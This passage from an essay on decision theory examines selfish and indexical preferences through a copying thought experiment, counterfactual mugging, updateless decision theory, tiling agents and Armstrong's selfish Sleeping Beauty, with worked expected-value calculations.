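Before the copying, Nora wants the chooser to give. (If she added up the copies' pleasure instead of averaging it, both numbers in the last column would double and her ranking would be the same.) But she can predict that the chooser, who will be just as selfish as Nora and will know which copy she is, will keep, because keeping gives her 1 and giving gives her 0. A pill that made each copy care about the other as much as about herself would raise Nora's expected pleasure from 0.5 to 1, so she should take it if doing so would otherwise reduce her expected pleasure by less than half a unit.

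Fallenstein's two AIs had no such reason to change. Each had a ranking that satisfied the axioms of expected utility. If Carol's AI had rewritten itself to want staples, the world would have contained fewer paperclips, which is worse by the ranking that AI already had. Only a designer who had given both AIs the same formula could regret the result. Nora is in that designer's position, because two agents are about to act on the formula "my pleasure" and she judges what they do by her own single ranking. So she does better by that ranking if she replaces "my pleasure" with "the pleasure of Nora's copies".

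An agent is reflectively consistent if it would not change its own preferences or decision rule if it could. Nora finds, using only her own values, that she is not reflectively consistent. The chooser has nothing to regret, because once she knows who she is, she gets more from keeping than from giving, and the pill would only take away a unit of pleasure.

Nora doesn't escape the problem by caring only about the copy that has her original body. She then has even more to gain by changing what the duplicate wants. Suppose a coin toss decides which copy gets the choice. She would like the original to keep and the duplicate to give, which is worth 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 2 = 1.5 to her. But the duplicate inherits her concern for "me", takes "me" to mean itself, and will keep, so Nora can expect only 0.5.

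### Three designs for a selfish agent

Wei Dai's post asks how anyone could build a selfish agent, and lists three designs.

In the first design, the agent's perceptions determine its utility. His example is AIXI, an idealised learning agent that no computer could run. A person who cares only about her own pleasure has the same design. Each of Nora's copies would count only the pleasure that copy feels.

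The second design is a fixed utility function over worlds, with a detailed description of the agent written into it from the start. Jones did something similar when he replaced "I" with "Jones". If the description fits both of Nora's copies, they will both want as much pleasure as possible for the two of them, and the chooser will give. If it fits only the copy with the original body, both will want as much pleasure as possible for that one. In either case, Nora and both her copies rank the options the same way.

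An agent with the third design has a utility function over worlds that changes as it observes things. It starts out caring about everyone, and after each observation it stops caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing. Nora's copies share all their observations until one reads "you will choose" and the other reads "you will not", and then each stops caring about the other.

According to Wei Dai, only the second design is reflectively consistent. He adds that people can't start out with it, because nobody is born with a detailed description of herself in her brain. Perhaps we have the first or third design, or perhaps we used to and have since changed ourselves to the second.

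One commenter thought people don't need a description to pick themselves out, since they can point at themselves. A memory address in a computer works like this. It keeps referring to the same data if someone moves the whole computer, though the same address on another computer would refer to something else. This may well be how ordinary self-concern works, but it doesn't help Nora. When her machine copies her, each copy's "me" refers to that copy, just as an address copied with a whole disk onto a second computer refers to the data on that computer.

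### Counterfactual mugging

In the post itself, Wei Dai faults the first and third designs for a different reason. Both refuse to pay in the counterfactual mugging, the coin-toss case to which Fallenstein compared the two maximizers' bargain. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes a version with smaller sums. Omega, who predicts you perfectly, asks you for $10 if a coin lands heads. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $100, provided you would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads, so Omega is asking you for the $10.

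Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(100) = 45$$

dollars, and being someone who refuses is worth nothing. After heads, paying simply costs you $10. An agent with the first design updates on what it sees, gives the tails world a probability of zero, and refuses. An agent with the third design refuses because it no longer cares about anyone who saw tails. If either could have rewired itself before the toss, it would have become an agent that pays.

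Some commenters doubted that AIXI has a definite answer to this problem. It considers only computable models of the world, but it isn't computable itself, so none of them can include it. Wei Dai's copying case was offered as an objection that might be easier to accept, in reply to someone who doubted that the mugging had a right answer. It does seem stronger. Someone who refuses Omega can say that her $10 would help nobody, because the coin didn't land tails, but in Nora's case the other copy is real and would enjoy the two units.

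The mugging also creates a problem for unselfish agents. Suppose Omega wants the $10 from a hospital's funds and would have paid the $100 to the same hospital if the coin had landed tails. An agent who cares only about the hospital has a world-based preference, but if she updates on heads, she will refuse, because paying would now leave the hospital $10 poorer. Before the toss, she would have wanted to bind herself to pay. Replacing "I" with a name solves Nora's problem, but it is not enough to make an agent reflectively consistent, because an agent who updates in the usual way can still want to change herself when someone rewards her for what she would have done.

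Not everyone agrees that she should bind herself in this way. She knows more after the toss than she did before it, so it can seem strange for her to carry out her earlier, less informed wishes. The usual answer is that she would have been $100 richer on tails only because she is the kind of person who pays on heads. Someone who cares only about what actually happens may accept that and still see no reason to pay now.

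### Choosing a plan before looking

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009. An agent who follows it does what she would have wanted to commit herself to if she had thought in advance about the situation she is now in. In the later of its two main versions, she picks a whole policy π and judges it by her prior:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_w P(w \mid \pi)\,U(w)$$

In the mugging, the policy "pay on heads" is worth $45, so she pays, and she does so without having tied her hands beforehand.

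She doesn't have to ignore evidence. Demski and his co-authors describe a variation in which Omega's coin may be biased, and Omega first shows you several practice tosses. Paying is worthwhile if the probability of heads, h, satisfies

$$-10h + 100(1-h) > 0$$

that is, if h is less than 10/11. If Omega asks what you would do after seeing those particular practice tosses, you should use them to estimate h and refuse if it is too high. But if Omega averages over all the practice tosses you might have seen, you should pay whatever they show, because the coin is fair on average. The agent uses the evidence when Omega's prediction does.

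The formula can't express an indexical preference, because U depends only on the world. Suppose Nora instead uses V(w, a) to score the policy "if you turn out to be the chooser, give". The resulting world is worth 0 when a is the chooser and 2 when a is the other copy, but she has to score the policy before either copy exists. She can average the two values to get 1, or weight them in some other way. Either way, her preference becomes world-based, because she gives each world a single number that doesn't depend on which copy is evaluating it.

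Updateless decision theory therefore doesn't show that indexical preferences are irrational. It can't be applied to Nora until she has decided how much each copy matters, and that decision already solves her problem.

### Agents that leave themselves alone

Demski and his co-authors ask more generally when an agent will want to stay as it is. They say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties is not motivated to change them. The term comes from an analogy with a pattern that repeats across a floor. This interests them partly because the builders of an AI system would like its safeguards to stay in place even if the system gets a chance to remove them.

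Their simplest theorem is about the updateless agent, which picks a whole policy at once. It assumes that the world is fair, meaning that a policy's value depends only on the behaviour it leads to. Take any policy that includes a self-modification, such as "rewire myself so that I will pay Omega". The agent could produce the same outward behaviour without the self-modification by choosing the policy "pretend to rewire myself, and pay Omega". The two policies are worth the same under the fairness assumption, so the agent has no reason to prefer one that includes self-modification.

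The proof scores both policies with the same utility function, and Nora's case shows why that matters. She values "take the pill, and the chooser gives" just as much as "don't take the pill, and the chooser gives". But she can't count on the second outcome, because without the pill the chooser will act on a different ranking.

Even an agent with a fixed utility function can fail to coordinate with itself if it follows the earlier version of updateless decision theory, which picks one action at a time in response to the current observation. For example, an agent might press a red or a green button, lose all memory of having done so, and then be told that this is the second round and press again. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing for one of each. If it thinks it pressed red in the first round with probability q, green is worth 10(1 − q) and red is worth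 5q, so it presses red whenever q is more than 2/3. It may therefore settle for $5 even though it has the same goals in both rounds, just as the rescue crews could both end up at the smaller hut.

Picking a whole policy avoids this trap, but Demski and colleagues think it is unrealistic because a powerful agent can't work out its response to everything in one huge calculation. They want an agent to be able to trust its later self without predicting its exact actions. They prove some results of this kind for the earlier version, under strong assumptions that rule out traps like the buttons, and they call all their proofs preliminary sketches.

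### Freezing or rewinding

An agent of Wei Dai's third design can see that its concern for others will keep shrinking. By its present values, its best option is to stop this by turning itself into an agent of the second design, with a permanent copy of its current values.

Wei Dai thinks a person might react differently. He thinks people judge their way of making decisions partly by something outside it, which he calls "normativity" or "philosophy" and finds mysterious. Someone might conclude that letting observations change her values was a mistake, and return to her earlier values. If she returns to the values she had before her first observation, she is no longer selfish.

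To see how much depends on this, give Nora's chooser a third option, which is three units of pleasure for a stranger.

| Whose values the chooser acts on | Who counts | What she picks |
|---|---|---|
| Her own, now that she knows she is the chooser | Herself | 1 unit for herself |
| Nora's, just before the copying | Both copies | 2 units for the other copy |
| Those from before her first observation | Everyone | 3 units for the stranger |

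If Nora freezes her values just before the copying, the chooser will act on the second row. If they are frozen only after the chooser has read her message, the chooser will act on the first row. The agent is reflectively consistent from then on in both cases, so Nora can't use reflective consistency to decide which row is right. How selfish she remains depends on when she happens to freeze her values. The third row doesn't depend on timing, but it requires Nora to give up her special concern for herself, when she only wanted to protect her copies from each other.

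Wei Dai mentions a third possibility, keeping an "irrational" way of deciding because one values not having a decision theory that is too alien. He doesn't choose among the three. His only firm conclusion is that selfishness may raise as many hard philosophical problems as altruism.

### What a selfish Sleeping Beauty should pay

Nora knows that there will be two copies, but Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, considers agents who don't know how many copies of them exist. He starts from the well-known Sleeping Beauty puzzle. On Sunday, experimenters put a woman called Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget the day, and wake her again on Tuesday. In another version, there is no original Beauty, and a machine creates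 one person on heads or two on tails, in identical rooms.

"Halfers" say that when Beauty wakes up, she should give heads a probability of 1/2, because she always knew she would wake up. "Thirders" say 1/3, because only one of the three possible awakenings follows heads. Armstrong sets this dispute aside and asks what she should do. Each time she wakes, someone offers her a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. What is the most she should pay for it?

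Let the price be x. If Beauty cares about the total, either because she wants everyone to be well off or because she wants to raise money for a cause, the tails world counts double, because she buys two tickets there. Buying is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2(1-x) = 1 - \tfrac{3}{2}x$$

so she should pay up to 2/3 of a pound. If she cares about the average among her copies, the second ticket adds nothing, and buying is worth

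$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-x) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-x) = \tfrac{1}{2} - x$$

so she should pay no more than 1/2. The two Beauties agree about the coin and about everything else in the experiment, and they bet differently only because they want different things. The average also depends on who else she includes. With one outsider in it, her limit is 4/7, and as the number of outsiders grows, it approaches 2/3.

A selfish Beauty is harder to deal with. Armstrong compares selfish copies to two nationalists who both believe in "my country right or wrong" but live in different countries. Like Francis and Charles, they share a rule but not a ranking. In the tails world, each selfish copy cares only about her own ticket. But what does she care about in the heads world, where only one person exists? Suppose the machine could have made either of two people, Sleeping Beauty or her exact duplicate Snow White. Armstrong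 finds two answers:

| What Beauty cares about | Heads, and she exists | Heads, and only Snow White exists | Tails | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The total | −x | −x | 2 − 2x | 2/3 |
| The average | −x | −x | 1 − x | 1/2 |
| Herself, "psychologically" | −x | −x | 1 − x | 1/2 |
| Herself, "physically" | −x | 0 | 1 − x | 2/3 |

A psychologically selfish Beauty counts whoever exists in the heads world as herself, because that person has exactly her mind. A physically selfish Beauty doesn't care what happens to Snow White if she herself was never made. Each of the two heads cases has a probability of 1/4, and she cares about only one of them, so the ticket is worth 1/2 − 3x/4 to her, which is positive when x is below 2/3.

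In ordinary life the two kinds of selfishness always lead to the same choices, so the word "selfish" was never precise enough to distinguish them. This makes "me" even harder to define for Beauty than it was for Alice. Alice had to decide which existing person or company the word stood for, and Beauty must also decide what it stands for in worlds where she might not exist.

Armstrong can derive the prices for unselfish agents by assuming that an agent can commit herself to a later decision. Selfish copies aren't bound by such commitments, because their preferences differ. For them he needs another principle, that agents should make the same decisions in two problems if the same joint decisions are possible in both and have the same value for each agent. He admits that some decision theorists would object to this principle, because it relies on identical copies making identical choices even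 though neither copy causes the other's choice.

### Learning which room she is in

Telling a selfish Beauty which room she is in can change what she wants as well as what she knows. Take the version with the machine, and suppose Beauty is psychologically selfish. She hasn't yet heard where she is, and considers the plan "if someone tells me I am in room 1, I will buy the ticket". On heads she is certainly in room 1. On tails she has only half a chance of being there, so only half of the gain counts for her:

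$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}(1-x) = \tfrac{1}{4} - \tfrac{3}{4}x$$

She would want to pay at most 1/3. Then she learns that she is in room 1. If she still treats the coin as fair, as Armstrong's method requires, the whole gain on tails is now hers, so she will pay up to 1/2. She has stopped caring about the person in room 2, just as Nora's chooser stopped caring about the other copy.

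A halfer who updated in the ordinary way would not have this problem. Learning that she is in room 1 would lower her probability of tails from 1/2 to 1/3, and her price would be 1/3 both before and after. So part of the problem comes from treating the news only as a change in whom she cares about, when it is also evidence about the coin.

Suppose experimenters toss a coin in front of 100 strangers who can't see it, tell 99 of them how it landed, and tell the last one the opposite. Almost anyone who hears "heads" would pay up to 99p for a ticket worth £1 if the coin landed heads. But suppose a selfish agent who hears "heads" averages over everyone who might be her, meaning everyone who heard "heads", and still treats heads and tails as equally likely. If the ticket costs £x, each of 99 such people gains £(1 − x) on heads, and a single person loses £x on tails. Averaging removes the effect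 of there being 99 people in one case and one in the other, so she will pay only 50p. If she averaged over all 100 strangers instead, the larger number of winners would affect the result, and she would pay up to 99p.

Any account of selfishness has to avoid this result, which is a good reason not to equate selfishness with caring about the average of one's possible selves. Armstrong doesn't think selfishness is a stable concept. He thinks selfish agents who can change their definition of selfishness will have a reason to, as Nora did.

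### "Now" and "me"

Nora's trouble resembles a more familiar one, which economists call hyperbolic discounting. Many people who would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days would also rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow. Suppose someone divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of days she has to wait. Today the later reward is worth 110/32, or about 3.4, to her, and the earlier one 100/31, or about 3.2. After 30 days, the earlier reward is worth 100 and the later one 110/2 = 55, so she changes her mind. If she sees this coming, she has a reason to lock the money away until day 31. Economists call preferences like hers time-inconsistent.

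The cause is the word "now" in her formula, which refers to a different day each time she uses it. But not every formula with "now" in it has this effect. Suppose instead that she multiplies the value of a reward by a fixed factor δ for each day of waiting. If $u_s$ is what she gets on day s, a stream of rewards seen from day t is worth

$$\sum_s \delta^{\,s-t} u_s = \delta^{-t} \sum_s \delta^{\,s} u_s$$

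The day she asks appears only in the factor in front of the sum, which rescales every stream of rewards equally and so never changes their order. With δ = 0.95, she prefers the $110 from the start and still prefers it on day 30, when it is worth 104.5. Her preference refers to "now" but is stable over time, much as two climbers on one rope could both want "my safety" without disagreeing.

This comparison suggests a way to defend selfish agents. A person who discounts hyperbolically can bargain with her later self, for example by agreeing to save a fixed amount each month, and a fully rational agent would settle all such disputes within herself. Perhaps Nora's copies can do the same. Anyone facing a copying machine would be sensible to commit in advance to caring about both copies, so on this view, a copy who cares only about herself has made the same kind of error as someone who can't stick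 to her savings plan.

Before the copies know which of them will choose, they can easily agree that the chooser will give, because each expects 1 unit if the chooser gives and 0.5 if she keeps. Once they know, the other copy has nothing to offer the chooser. If both copies had a choice, they could trade, and each would end up with two units instead of one. With only one choice, the chooser loses a unit by honouring the bargain, so she will honour it only if she already cares about keeping her word or about the other copy. The argument shows that Nora should want her copies to be generous, but not that a selfish chooser has made a mistake.

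People seem to have preferences of this kind. Many of us would probably want the one unit if we woke up as the chooser, even if we had hoped the day before that the chooser would give. That may also be why the advice to pay Omega seems odd to so many people. The person holding the $10 may not care as much about the one who would have seen tails as about herself, though updateless decision theory assumes she does.
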